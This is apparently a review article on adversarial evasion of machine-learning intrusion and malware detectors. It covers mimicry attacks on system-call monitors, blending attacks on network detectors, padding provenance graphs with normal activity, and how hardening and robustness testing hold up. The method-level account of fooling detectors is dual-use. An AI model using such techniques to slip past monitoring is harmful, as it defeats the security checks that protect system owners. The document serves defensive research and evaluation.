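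An attacker also controls only part of what the detector measures. For example, if a feature is the number of connections a computer makes per minute, it includes connections made by programs other than the malware. The malware can increase that number but can't easily reduce it.

### What an attacker can change on a host

An attack on a host requires certain actions. An intruder who wants a hidden administrator account, for example, must write to the file that lists the accounts. Programs request such actions from the operating system through system calls, and many host detectors record these calls.

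An attacker can evade a detector that monitors system calls by reordering some calls, replacing one with an equivalent, and adding calls that have no effect. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) found that nearly every system call could be made to have no effect. They also point out that an attacker can often take over a program without making any system call, by exploiting a memory error. A detector that monitors only system calls can't detect the takeover itself, so it has to detect what the intruder does next.

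### The first mimicry attacks

In a mimicry attack, the intruder carries out the malicious steps within a sequence of actions that the detector accepts as normal. Wagner and Soto introduced mimicry attacks using a type of detector that Stephanie Forrest and colleagues developed as the target. The detector records every run of six consecutive system calls that a program makes in normal use, and treats any other run as an anomaly.

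Let *A* be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, including all versions with filler. A mimicry attack exists if and only if

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

Simple state machines can describe both sets for this kind of detector, and a program can check whether they overlap in less than a second.

Wagner and Soto tried this on pH, a research detector trained on two days of downloads from a file server. pH caught an existing attack on that server. They searched for a way to hide the attack but found none, because no normal sequence led to three of the calls it used. They then changed the attack to add a hidden administrator account instead of opening a command prompt for the intruder, so it no longer needed those three calls. They searched again and found a sequence that pH would accept, with eight malicious steps spread among more than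 130 calls, and the work took a few hours.

The researchers never built or ran the modified attack. They checked the sequence against a similar but stricter detector, and they studied only one attack on one server program. The result shows that mimicry was possible, but not how often it would be possible. It also shows that the detector had some effect, since the attacker had to settle for a different goal.

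Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors also record each system call's arguments, such as which file it opens, and whether the call failed. Later detectors added information about which functions were active when a program made a call. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues report in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) that attack researchers responded with a more sophisticated form of mimicry that could evade most detectors based on system calls.

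### Blending into network traffic

Fogla and colleagues applied the same idea to network traffic. Attackers were already encrypting their malicious code differently each time so no fixed signature would match it, but encrypted code contains an unusual mix of bytes. PAYL, a research detector, exploits this by recording how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length.

A blending attack encodes the malicious code in bytes that are common in normal traffic, then pads the packet until its byte frequencies match the normal profile. The part that exploits the vulnerability and the part that decodes the malicious code must stay intact to work, so the padding also has to compensate for their bytes.

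The researchers first set PAYL's threshold so that it caught every attack disguised by the best existing tool. At that setting, blended attacks evaded it at every packet length they tried. They then made PAYL stricter, but even when it flagged one normal packet in ten, which no network operator could tolerate, an attack spread over five packets of 730 bytes got through. Counting pairs of adjacent bytes instead of single bytes helped only slightly, because normal packets also scored higher on that measure and the threshold had to rise.

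### Hiding in a graph of system activity

Newer host detectors represent a computer's activity as a provenance graph. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are events, such as a process reading a file. Everything an intruder does remains linked to the program they entered through, so activity they add as cover should look suspicious by association.

Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, examined five of these detectors and found that the links give little protection in practice. A detector has to reduce a huge graph to a short list of numbers, so it first cuts the graph into small pieces. One looks no more than three steps from any node, and another follows paths of at most ten steps. Beyond that distance, the detectors can't distinguish an intruder's web browsing from anyone else's.

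The attacker in this study could only add activity, and only in processes they controlled, leaving the attack itself unchanged. Against detectors that sum or average over all the pieces of activity, such an attacker adds normal activity until the malicious part has little effect on the result.

Suppose one detector raises an alarm when more than 5% of a program's activity is unfamiliar, and another raises an alarm when it counts more than 20 unfamiliar pieces of activity.

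| Activity | Unfamiliar pieces | All pieces | Alarm above 5% | Alarm above 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 40 | 200 | 20%, flagged | flagged |
| Attack with added normal activity | 40 | 1,000 | 4%, missed | flagged |
| Busy, harmless server | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5%, passes | flagged |

The count is monotone and, like the monotone malware detectors, pays for it with a false alarm, here on the busy server.

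The detector ProvDetector checks only the 20 most unusual paths in the graph instead of using averages. An attacker can fill those 20 places with activity that is rare but occurred in training, so that the real attack isn't checked. Checking every path would largely prevent this, but would probably cause more false alarms.

Goyal and colleagues evaded every detector they tested with each of more than 100 attack graphs, but this is weaker evidence than the number suggests because 100 of the graphs are recordings of a single attack. The more realistic test used a drill in which a professional red team (hired attackers) broke into a small network. Adding 80,000 events, less than 2% of the normal activity in the data, was enough to evade detection. A combination of techniques also evaded three detectors running together.

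The researchers compared their method with a general-purpose attack that learns by trial and error. After seven days of training, that attack had never evaded the simplest detector, whereas their method needed about two seconds per attempt. Knowing how a detector summarizes activity helped far more than computing power. Their method also required no new malicious code, since it made harmless additions to existing recordings of attacks.

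### How much real attackers know

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue that many published attacks assume access to the detector that real attackers lack. Zhuang and colleagues similarly object that many defenses train on attacks calculated with full access to the model. The mimicry attacks don't need full access, but they need some knowledge of the detector.

| Attack | Knowledge of normal behavior | Knowledge of the detector |
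|---|---|---|
| Mimicry with system calls | Part of the target's record of normal sequences | Its method |
| Blending into traffic | 8 to 40 normal packets | Its method |
| Mimicry in graphs | The target's activity logs, or a good guess at their contents | How it summarizes the graph |

Wagner and Soto anticipated the objection that an attacker would not know how the detector works or what behavior is normal. They argued that a detector's code will leak if many sites use it, and that an attacker can learn what is normal from other machines, because computers with the same system and configuration behave alike. They did not test how well this would work.

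Goyal and colleagues provide some evidence that an intruder can evade detectors without knowing their exact settings or the victim's exact habits. They changed an important setting in each of three detectors and reused attacks designed for the old settings. Every attack still succeeded at 14 of the 15 settings, and 86% of attacks succeeded at the remaining one, although at a few of the settings the detector detected almost nothing to begin with. They also ran a live attack in which the intruder knew that the victim used a web browser but not which sites they visited. The intruder visited other popular sites as cover, and none of the three detectors raised an alarm. This test was fairly easy, since the victim's normal activity consisted of visits to two websites.

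Access matters more when the attacker calculates an attack on a substitute model. Zhuang and colleagues transferred such attacks between nine traffic detectors. On one dataset, the success rate against a different detector ranged from 2% to 96%, depending on the pair of detectors. The rates are all even numbers, which suggests only 50 samples per pair, but a range that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

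The objection is therefore strong against attacks that depend on a detector's exact weights, but weaker against mimicry, which exploits the general design. Secrecy might still help if the secret is a random choice and not the method. Fogla and colleagues suggest counting pairs of bytes a certain distance apart, with each detector choosing the distance at random. An attacker who had read the code would still have to guess the distance. They report only preliminary results on how well such a detector models normal traffic, not on how well it resists attack.

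### Training network detectors under traffic constraints

Zhuang and colleagues hardened a detector of encrypted malware traffic, called NashAE, using simulated attacks that obey the four groups of limits described above. NashAE combines four simple models and gives each a weight. The simulated attacker has several attack methods and also gives each a weight. It can't see inside the detector, so it works out its edits on a substitute and then corrects them to fit the traffic rules. With *w*ₑ for the defender's weights and *w*ₐ for the attacker's, the training looks for

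min over *w*ₑ of [ max over *w*ₐ of *g*(*w*ₑ, *w*ₐ) ]

where *g* is the attack success rate. This resembles the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that each side chooses a mixture. The two sides take turns adjusting their weights, and the researchers report stable results after 15 rounds.

The researchers compared NashAE with ordinary combinations of models and with two earlier hardened detectors, Omni and NashRL. Against an attacker who used all the methods equally, the three hardened detectors each caught more than 80% of the altered traffic in a botnet dataset, while most of the ordinary combinations caught less than half. The researchers then let the attacker adjust the mix of methods to suit each detector. Omni's detection rate fell to 22%, while NashRL and NashAE, which are both derived from a game against an attacker, stayed at around 80%. On a second dataset, with an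 attack twice as strong, NashAE caught about 75% and NashRL less than 60%.

The drop for Omni is the most informative result because it shows how much a test with a fixed attacker can overstate robustness. But even the adaptive attacker only changed the proportions of a given set of methods, without inventing new ones.

The experiment also doesn't show that the traffic rules caused the improvement, because Zhuang and colleagues didn't train a version without them. In the botnet experiment of Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on edits that broke the rules protected just as well as training on edits that obeyed them. Zhuang and colleagues also acknowledge that they edited only features, not actual traffic.

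NashAE's performance on unaltered traffic is uncertain. To four decimal places, its reported precision, recall and F1 match those of one ordinary detector on the first dataset and those of a different one on the second. The matches are unlikely to be a coincidence and may come from a copying error.

### Simulated attack activity for host detectors

Host detectors have few attacks to train on. The red-team recordings that Goyal and colleagues used contain only four, and researchers mostly keep such data for testing. Many of them also object in principle to training on attacks. Goyal and colleagues note that it builds in assumptions about how attackers behave, which the field considers unsound.

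*MirGuard* (Sang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gets around the shortage by simulating manipulation of the graph, without staging any intrusions. The software changes a set proportion of a provenance graph's nodes, edges or features. Rules exclude changes that could not occur on a real computer, such as a direct link between a file and a network connection, since only a process can connect the two. The detector then learns to give altered versions of the same graph similar representations and unrelated graphs dissimilar ones.

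After this training, the software sorts the representations into clusters. It scores new activity *x* by its distance to the nearest cluster center, relative to the average distance in training:

score(*x*) = min over *i* of ‖*x* − *c*ᵢ‖ / average distance

Here *c*ᵢ is the center of cluster *i*, and a score above a set threshold raises an alarm. An attacker who adds a few normal-looking connections should now move *x* less than before, because the detector has learned to ignore such changes.

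Sang and colleagues tested the detector on five types of attack, some of which tampered with the training data instead of the activity being examined. They report an average F1 above 96%, and that the area under the ROC curve fell by less than 10% when the attacker manipulated the graph. Building the training material required knowledge of how processes, files and connections can relate to each other, but not the ability to break into a computer.

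They credit the realism of the changes, which they contrast with random ones. This can't be confirmed from the overall scores, because the method also gives the detector many different versions of each graph, and variety alone might explain much of the gain. McFadden and colleagues attributed their improvement in Android malware detection to variety, in an experiment where both sets of training attacks were realistic.

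### Detectors that added activity should not fool

Several recent host detectors try to remove the weaknesses that mimicry exploits. *SoK* (2026), a review of how host detectors reason about time, mentions R-CAID, which ties its representation of activity to the root cause. In principle, an intruder's cover activity would stay connected to the point of entry even if the two were far apart in the graph.

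*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns which behavior belongs to which identity, so that normal activity from the wrong source looks more suspicious instead of less. Its performance stayed stable against the attack software that Goyal and colleagues released, but they wrote that software to evade older detectors. An adaptive attacker would presumably choose cover activity that suits the identity of the process they had taken over.

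*Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents CAPTAIN, a detector that uses rules with adjustable settings rather than anomaly detection. A mimicry attack had no effect on it, but the neural-network detector in the same test also partly resisted the attack, so the attack may have been weak. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban observe that evasions based only on how often events occur work less well against newer detectors, which also consider the order and meaning of events. These results show that old attacks fail against new designs, but they do not show that the designs would withstand an adaptive attacker.

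None of these tests comes with a proof like the one for monotone malware detectors. Explicit rules don't guarantee robustness either. *SoK* cites an analysis of a public collection of detection rules, which found that small changes to a command could evade many of the rules.

Any guarantee for a host detector would also depend on the logs being intact. Goyal and colleagues and Sang and colleagues assume, as do most researchers in this area, that the attacker can't tamper with the logs. An intruder with enough control over the computer may be able to delete or falsify records, and a detector that withstands every possible addition to the logs could still miss an attack whose events never reached it.

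## Whether hardening holds against attacks the defender did not train on

After one round of retraining, the toy detector still missed malware that added the icon set, because none of the training examples contained it. A defender who knew attackers could add icon sets could have moved that feature's weight towards zero without waiting for an example.

The three positions on what a defender needs differ on this question. If hardening against one set of attacks also stops others, a good attack generator gives lasting protection. If it doesn't, the defender has to keep finding new attacks and hardening the detector against them. A detector can be designed to resist a whole class of changes without listing each one, but the defender still has to choose the right class.

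### More gadgets of the same kind

McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the gadgets, the pieces of benign code that their Android attack generator adds to malware. Attackers with full access to the hardened detectors then tried to evade them six times, first with the same half and then with another tenth of the full set added each time. The table gives the learned attacker's success rate with half the gadgets and with all of them.

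| Detectors hardened with | Attacker has the same half | Attacker has the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Variants from the learned attacker | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Variants from APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |

In the earlier experiment, where the defender had trained on the full set, the same attacker with the same gadgets succeeded 9.9% of the time. Most of the difference between 9.9% and 91.3% must therefore come from the gadgets the defender had not trained on.

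Like the others, the withheld gadgets came from benign apps and could only add features, so they were not a new technique. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular additions as evidence that an app is harmless, but not added code in general.

A better search strategy did not make up for the gadgets the defender lacked. Training on the learned attacker's variants beat training on APG's by about 41 percentage points when the attacker and defender had the same half of the gadgets, but by only about 5 points when the attacker had the full set.

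A monotone detector such as MalSets would not have this problem. Its designers had to foresee that attackers would add code, but they did not have to predict which code.

The test is severe in one respect, because the attacker's options doubled while the detector stayed the same. If attackers found new gadgets gradually, a defender would have time to retrain. But the test is also lenient, because real attackers can do more than add benign code.

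### From one realizable attack to another

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained Android detectors on several realizable attacks. The attacker knows which features a detector uses but never queries it. One attack encrypts text in an app's code, another hides suspicious function calls and addresses, and two change how the app requests permissions, one for all of them and the other for a random selection.

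The researchers used 40 malicious apps for retraining and 100 others for testing. For comparison, they retrained the same detectors on two feature-space attacks. One was the search that Tong and colleagues had used on PDF detectors, and the other flipped random features until the detector made a mistake. The table gives the share of altered apps that each detector caught.

| Detector and attack | Original | Retrained on the same attack | Retrained on searched edits | Retrained on random edits |
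|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, concealed calls | 65% | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Linear, encrypted text | 80% | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| Linear, all permissions | 42% | 88% | 53% | 55% |
| Linear, some permissions | 47% | 84% | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network, concealed calls | 77% | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Neural network, encrypted text | 84% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Neural network, all permissions | 61% | 88% | 50% | 62% |
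| Neural network, some permissions | 59% | 81% | 51% | 63% |

With 100 test apps, differences of a few points could be due to chance, so the results for the neural network and the first two attacks show very little. The differences are clearer for the permission attacks, where detectors retrained on the attack itself caught 18 to 33 points more than those retrained on the better of the two feature-space attacks. Retraining on the searched edits made the neural network worse at catching these attacks. Retraining hardly affected ordinary detection, as ROC AUC stayed at about 99% or higher.

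These attacks make the same kind of change whatever the detector does, so retraining on one mainly teaches a detector to recognize the traces of that change. Berger and colleagues report that such retraining only sometimes protects against other realizable attacks. This matches the mixed results for PDF detectors trained on EvadeML and for the Android network trained on PK-Greedy. Rullo cites Zainab and colleagues, who also found that hardening helped in some cases but did not consistently protect against different attack strategies.

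The results of McFadden and colleagues suggest part of the explanation. Training on the learned attacker also protected detectors against APG, which searches differently but uses the same gadgets. That protection failed when the learned attacker was given new gadgets. Hardening may therefore carry over more easily to an attacker who searches differently than to one who can make different changes. This holds only if the training attacks are varied enough, since training on APG gave little protection against the learned attacker even when both used the same gadgets.

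### New malware and larger attacks

An attacker can also use an old technique on new malware. Li and colleagues studied this with their Windows image detector, which they trained on a fixed collection of malware from March to May 2024 plus 500 newly labelled files each month. The training pushes the network to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it learned from the old files still applies to the new ones. They tested each monthly version on the following month's malware. Between 35% and 50% of the families in each test month had not appeared the month before.

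Hardening against MalGuise, the generator that alters program files, cut the evasion rate on the following month's malware from 13% to 5%. The protection therefore still worked on new malware families when the attacker kept making the same kind of change. However, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, which in one test was 54 files, so the result may not apply to malware that is harder to recognize.

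Increasing the size of an attack did much more damage. In one set of experiments, gradient-based attacks could change each pixel of a file's image by up to 2/255 of the full range. The two best hardening methods reduced the success rate of these attacks to between 2% and 5%. At a limit of 8/255, even the most robust of these detectors missed 70% of the altered samples at a false alarm rate of 2%. A detector hardened at the higher limit missed 9%.

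The attacker in this test used the same algorithm with a larger budget. Li and colleagues call the failure robustness overfitting, meaning that the detector learned to resist changes within the training limit but little beyond it. They conclude that robustness depends on both the detector and the particular threat. Their pixel edits don't correspond to working programs, so the test is evidence about how hardening generalizes, not about a practical way to evade the detector.

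### Three years of updates

A defender would have to keep updating the detector as ordinary malware and benign software changed, even if attackers learned nothing new. McFadden and colleagues tested five approaches over three years. Those that updated the detector used 400 newly labelled apps a month, chosen because the detector was least certain about them. The most elaborate approach also generated evasive variants of each period's new malware and added them to the update. The table gives F1 over the three years and the success rates of a white-box and a black-box attacker.

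| Treatment of the detector | F1 | White-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hardened or updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated on real apps | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, updated on real apps | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updated on real apps and fresh attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating detectors on real apps greatly improved ordinary detection but left unhardened detectors almost as easy to evade as before. It also partly undid earlier hardening, raising the white-box attacker's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh attacks to each update prevented most of this loss of robustness and lowered F1 by less than one point.

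The attackers in this test learned their policies in the original training period and did not retrain as the detectors changed, which probably makes the success rates much too low. New attackers trained against detectors hardened once succeeded 9.9% of the time over two years of malware, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker in this test. The 0.6% result therefore shows that continual hardening preserved resistance to an old attacker, but not how well an attacker who retrained every month would do. The gadgets also stayed the same, so the test does not combine new malware with new capabilities.

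Detectors that nobody updates also become easier to evade as they age. In the black-box tests, the learned attacker evaded unhardened detectors with 78.7% of the malware from the first year after training, 89.4% from the second and 95.4% from the third. These figures cover only malware that the detectors caught before the attacker altered it.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines a longer period, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. It compares detectors trained on a single year with detectors retrained on all the data up to that year, and tests both on later years. Neither group is trained on attacks, so the comparison helps show what new real data can do on its own.

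The study covers seven types of detector and two sets of features. One set lists the permissions and similar items that an app declares, and the other counts the system calls the app makes on an emulator or a real phone. The attack edits an app's feature list using one gradient step on a simple substitute model, then gives the edited list to the detector without building the corresponding app.

The table gives the loss of robust accuracy in percentage points, compared with a test on apps from the same year as the training data. It also gives the share of correct verdicts that the attack reversed. Both measures include benign apps.

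| Features and device | Loss, single year | Loss, all earlier data | Reversed, single year | Reversed, all earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared items, emulator | 10.5 | 3.6 | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Declared items, phone | 9.6 | 1.4 | 18.2% | 23.6% |
| System calls, emulator | 18.0 | 22.7 | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| System calls, phone | 16.9 | 18.7 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Retraining reduced the loss for declared items but increased it for system calls. According to the paper's text, retraining also made attacks less successful, but in its figures the attack reversed more verdicts after retraining in all four settings. The smaller loss for declared items is therefore weak evidence that real data made the detectors harder to evade.

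The system-call detectors also became less accurate on unaltered apps after retraining, falling from 74.3% to 60.5% on the emulator. The researchers suggest that data from earlier years can interfere with learning about recent apps, so a larger collection of real samples isn't always better.

### Families with only a few known samples

At the start of a new malware campaign, a defender may have only a few samples. Rullo's method, Phantomware, is meant to get more use out of them. The detector in this study, a version of MalConv, converts each file into 128 numbers, which its last layer uses to classify the file. Phantomware generates more of these 128-number lists without creating any files.

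1. Choose benign files whose lists lie close to those of the new family or at the outer edge of benign software.
2. Calculate the difference between the family's average list and the average of the chosen benign ones, giving the most weight to numbers that separate the two groups well. Call the result Δ.
3. Move a benign list *g* in that direction to get *g* + αΔ, with α picked at random between 0.1 and 1.
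4. Label the results as malware and retrain the detector's last layer on them, together with real files.

Rullo simulated new campaigns with 57 families of Windows malware. For each family, Rullo trained the detector on five samples from that family and about 44,500 from the others, then tested it on the family's ten most recent samples. MalConv caught 510 of the 570 test samples. After retraining with 50 synthetic lists for each family it had performed poorly on, it caught 558.

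False alarms also rose, from below 1% of benign files to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. Some of the improvement may come from flagging more files of every kind, since the comparison doesn't hold the false alarm rate constant. Another experiment is consistent with this explanation. Rullo replaced Δ with a direction calculated from an unrelated family, and the correct family's direction gave better results for only 14 of 23 families.

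Rullo also retrained the detector on program files that 11 existing attack methods had altered to evade it. Detection was similar to Phantomware's except for five families, where Phantomware did better. False alarms were slightly more frequent and exceeded 10% for three families. Running all 11 methods took about 655 minutes per family, compared with about six minutes for Phantomware, even though Rullo did not check whether the altered files still worked.

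The number of altered files mattered less than the method that produced them. The original detector caught one of ten test samples from the Vflooder family. Retraining on five files from one attack raised this to ten, while retraining on 49 files from another raised it only to four. Combining files from several weak attacks did not help. This fits the explanation McFadden and colleagues gave for their results, that varied attacks make better training material. However, ten test samples per family are too few for a precise comparison.

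Rullo also proves that no attack generator can guarantee even one evasive variant for every piece of malware and every detector. There may be no such variant, or the search may not find one in the time available. If none exists, the detector already catches every working variant of that malware, so this case is a weak objection to using generators for hardening. A failed search is a more serious problem, because the defender cannot tell from it whether the detector is safe.

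After retraining with Phantomware, the detector caught 96% of 1,961 files that Rullo had altered to evade the original version. This was not an adaptive test, because the files were not altered to evade the retrained version. In the experiments of McFadden and colleagues, more than half of the variants that evaded one detector failed to evade another, even without hardening. The retrained detector may therefore have caught some of the files simply because it differed from the original, not because it was hardened.

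### Better attack generators or more real samples

These results could mean that defenders need either ever better attack generators or a steady supply of new real samples. The best evidence for generators is the three-year Android test, in which monthly updates on real apps left attack success at 98.2%, while updates that included generated attacks reduced it to 0.6%. A detector learns little about disguises from malware that was not disguised to evade it.

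But none of the new malware in that test was disguised against the detector. A real supply of new malware would include some of the evasive malware that attackers were using. Herzog and colleagues did train their detectors on altered apps, but attackers still evaded one of them about a quarter of the time. A defender who labels only the apps that the detector is unsure about will also miss malware that it confidently classifies as benign, even though those samples would help most.

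The capability test is evidence against relying on ever better generators. The stronger generator lost most of its advantage when the attacker gained new gadgets, and a more powerful search through the old ones would probably not have helped. The defender needed to know more of the changes available to the attacker, and here could have found them by extracting more code from benign apps. For techniques that do more than add benign code, the most reliable source is probably real attacks that analysts have examined in detail.

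A defender who has identified a new technique may not need many examples of it. Berger and colleagues used only 40 malicious apps to raise a linear detector's success against one permission attack from 42% to 88%. But they could run the attack themselves and repeat it against each retrained detector. A defender with 40 captured samples and no way to reproduce the technique would have less to work with. The attacker in that study also did not adapt.

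On balance, the evidence supports learning from real samples which changes attackers make, then using a generator to apply those changes to the defender's own malware at each update. The generator has to produce varied attacks, but it does not have to invent techniques that attackers have not used yet. The defender remains exposed between an attacker's first use of a new technique and the first captured sample. None of these experiments measures how long this exposure lasts, because none has a defender learn new techniques from captured samples while the attacker keeps adapting.

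## Whether robustness can be tested without producing attacks

A defender who hardens a detector without working evasive malware still has to check whether the hardening worked. For example, Tong and colleagues trained PDF detectors on edited feature lists, but they needed EvadeML's working PDFs to learn that many files could still evade two of the detectors. So testing a detector might require working evasive malware even if training it doesn't.

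### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

When an attack fails, a better attack using the same capabilities might still succeed, so a measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

Suppose a tester adds harmless features to the toy malware one at a time, and removes each one if the verdict stays the same. Each addition lowers the score from 5 to 3, which is still above the threshold, so the tester finds no evasive variant and reports perfect robustness. But any two additions together lower the score to 1 and evade the detector.

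Suppose the defender then adds a second check that flags any program with all three harmless features. An attack that always adds all three used to succeed every time, but now it always fails. An attacker who knows about the check adds only two and evades both the detector and the check. To measure robustness, the tester, like this attacker, has to work out how the defense stops attacks and design a new attack that gets around it.

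This rule comes from research on image recognition. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that many published defenses only disrupted the search for attacks, and that a redesigned search still found them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke other defenses whose designers had already tried to test them with attacks tailored to them.

Malware detectors have the same problem. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested defenses that switch between several models so the attacker has no fixed target. Attacks designed for these defenses raised the evasion rate by up to 50% compared with earlier attacks.

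### A second test of Android defenses

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested seven published defenses and an undefended neural network on 10,000 DREBIN features. Four of the defenses (DNN+, KDE, DLA and ICNN) add a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. Two (AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA) use adversarial training, and PAD-SMA combines both approaches. The attacker had white-box access and edited feature lists.

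Gradient-based attacks are awkward to use on features that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether an app has a permission, because they treat features as continuous and may change one from 0 to 0.3. Earlier attacks rounded each value at 0.5 or rounded it randomly, which often undid the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rank the features by the size of the suggested change, switch them one at a time, and stop as soon as the app passes as benign. With this rounding, an existing attack called CW evaded the detector PAD-SMA 36.82% of the time, compared with 8.25% for the better of the older methods, so the older rounding had made the detector look much more robust than it was.

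Their own attack, σ-binary, uses this rounding and searches for the edit δ that minimizes

*L*₁(*x* + δ) + *C* × *L*₂(*x* + δ) + (1/*d*) × Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

*L*₁ measures how far the malware detector is from a benign verdict, and *L*₂ measures how far the second detector's score is above its alarm threshold. The attack tries several values of *C* to balance the two. The last term approximates the share of the *d* features that change. When σ is small, each fraction is close to 1 if its feature changes noticeably and 0 if it doesn't change. Unlike a simple count, the sum has a gradient that the search can follow.

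The table gives attack success rates, counting an app as caught if either detector flags it. In the second column, the attack ignores the second detector. The next three columns are for an adaptive attack that can change up to 10 features, up to 50, or any number.

| Defense | Ignoring second detector | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | No limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
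| DNN+ | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 6.22% |
| KDE | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 5.53% |
| DLA | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4.28% |
| ICNN | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 10.63% |
| AT-rFGSM | – | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | – | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

Adapting the attack had the largest effect on PAD-SMA, where the success rate rose from 3.32% to 94.56%. A tester who didn't account for the second detector would have concluded that PAD-SMA was almost impossible to evade.

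Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report that PAD-SMA had also done well in earlier tests, keeping its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes, so none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. σ-binary cut its robust accuracy to 5.44%, a success rate of 94.56%. Most of this drop did not require the new attack. One version of PGD succeeded 79.90% of the time after the researchers tuned it to the defense and used their rounding method, and an older attack that imitates benign apps without using gradients succeeded 67.20% of the time. The researchers attribute the earlier results to attacks that ran for too few steps and used the same settings against every defense.

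Testing with a weak attack can also rank defenses wrongly. One version of PGD evaded AT-MaxMA 32.76% of the time and PAD-SMA 69.14% of the time, which makes AT-MaxMA look far more robust. But another version evaded AT-MaxMA 91.75% of the time. AT-MaxMA is clearly better only against small changes, and there was little difference between the two defenses when σ-binary could change any number of features.

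Even the measured robustness came with many false alarms. If one app in 1,000 is malicious, PAD-SMA would raise about 100 false alarms for each malicious app. Raising its thresholds until it was usable would presumably make it even easier to evade.

### What a feature-space test says about real malware

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi edited lists of app features but did not build any apps. Their results disprove the claim that PAD-SMA withstands feature edits, and the test was fair because the earlier results also came from gradient-based attacks on features. But the results don't show that an attacker could disguise 94.56% of real malware. Some of the edited lists may not correspond to any working app, and building apps from the others could add side-effect features that make the evasion fail.

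The number of features changed roughly indicates how hard these attacks would be to build. Half of the successful attacks changed 13 features or fewer against PAD-SMA, 30 or fewer against AT-MaxMA, and 4 or fewer against the undefended network. Many edits of this size are probably feasible, since the code transplants of Pierazzi and colleagues worked on real apps, but only testing real apps against these defenses could show how many.

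A defender learns more from a feature-space test when the attack fails than when it succeeds, because a realizable attack can't exist without a feature-space one, as Pierazzi and colleagues proved. A failed search doesn't prove that no feature-space attack exists, but it is good evidence if the search was thorough and adaptive. Such a search requires skill in machine learning and optimization, and it doesn't produce any malware.

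### Mistaken assumptions in robustness tests

Bostani and colleagues identify four assumptions that can make a robustness test misleading, even when the attack is strong.

Testers often assume that robust accuracy is enough to judge a hardening method. A high score may only mean that the detector was robust before hardening. Bostani and colleagues instead measure how much of the possible improvement the hardening achieved:

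relative robustness = 100 × (hardened − original) / (100 − original)

The Windows detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues trained on PGD had a robust accuracy of 76.83% but a relative robustness of only about 2%, because the original detector's robust accuracy was already 76.25%. Training on the realistic attack gave a relative robustness of 80%. Relative robustness is useful for comparing training methods, but a defender choosing a detector still needs to know how many attacks would succeed.

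The assumption that a white-box attack represents the worst case can also be wrong. In most tests by Bostani and colleagues on networks trained with PGD on DREBIN features, the black-box EvadeDroid did more damage than the white-box PK-Greedy. The two attacks make different changes to apps, and knowing a detector's weights doesn't help an attacker who can't make the changes needed to evade it. Bostani and colleagues therefore recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

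They also question whether averaging repeated runs makes a result reliable. In their preliminary tests, the F1 of the same model varied between runs with identical settings, and repeating every run is impractical in a large study. They recommend fixing the random choices so that others can reproduce the result. This advice is less convincing than the rest, because a reproducible result could still be unusually high or low. A defender who has to trust one detector would do better to repeat its test several times.

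The remaining assumption, that an attack is realistic if the malware still works, can fail. Some attacks on Windows detectors add bytes to parts of a file that never run, and ordinary preprocessing may discard those bytes before the detector examines the file. Hardening a detector against such an attack can look valuable in a test but add nothing in practice if preprocessing already stops the attack.

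### Defenses that outsiders attacked

A defender can have other people produce the attacks. In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, contestants alter malware so that it evades learned detectors and still works. The organizers added a defense track in 2020. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered but submitted only two valid defenses. Contestants attacked these two and a third detector supplied by the organizers. They could examine the supplied detector, but only the designers of the other two knew how those worked.

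The winning defense came from a team at the Technische Universität Braunschweig. The team's paper, *Against All Odds* (2020), describes a system that combines several different classifiers with a stateful defense, which takes earlier submissions into account. It resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers, but not all of them. Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin achieved the maximum score in the attack track by getting every one of their samples past all three detectors. One of the detectors was their own, but they had no inside knowledge of the winning defense.

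Testers have to check that altered malware still works. Counting broken files as evasions makes a detector look less robust than it is, whereas testing with a weak attack makes it look more robust. During the last five days of the competition, a software fault let the system accept samples that crashed. After the organizers corrected the scores, the contestant who had led at the close lost first place.

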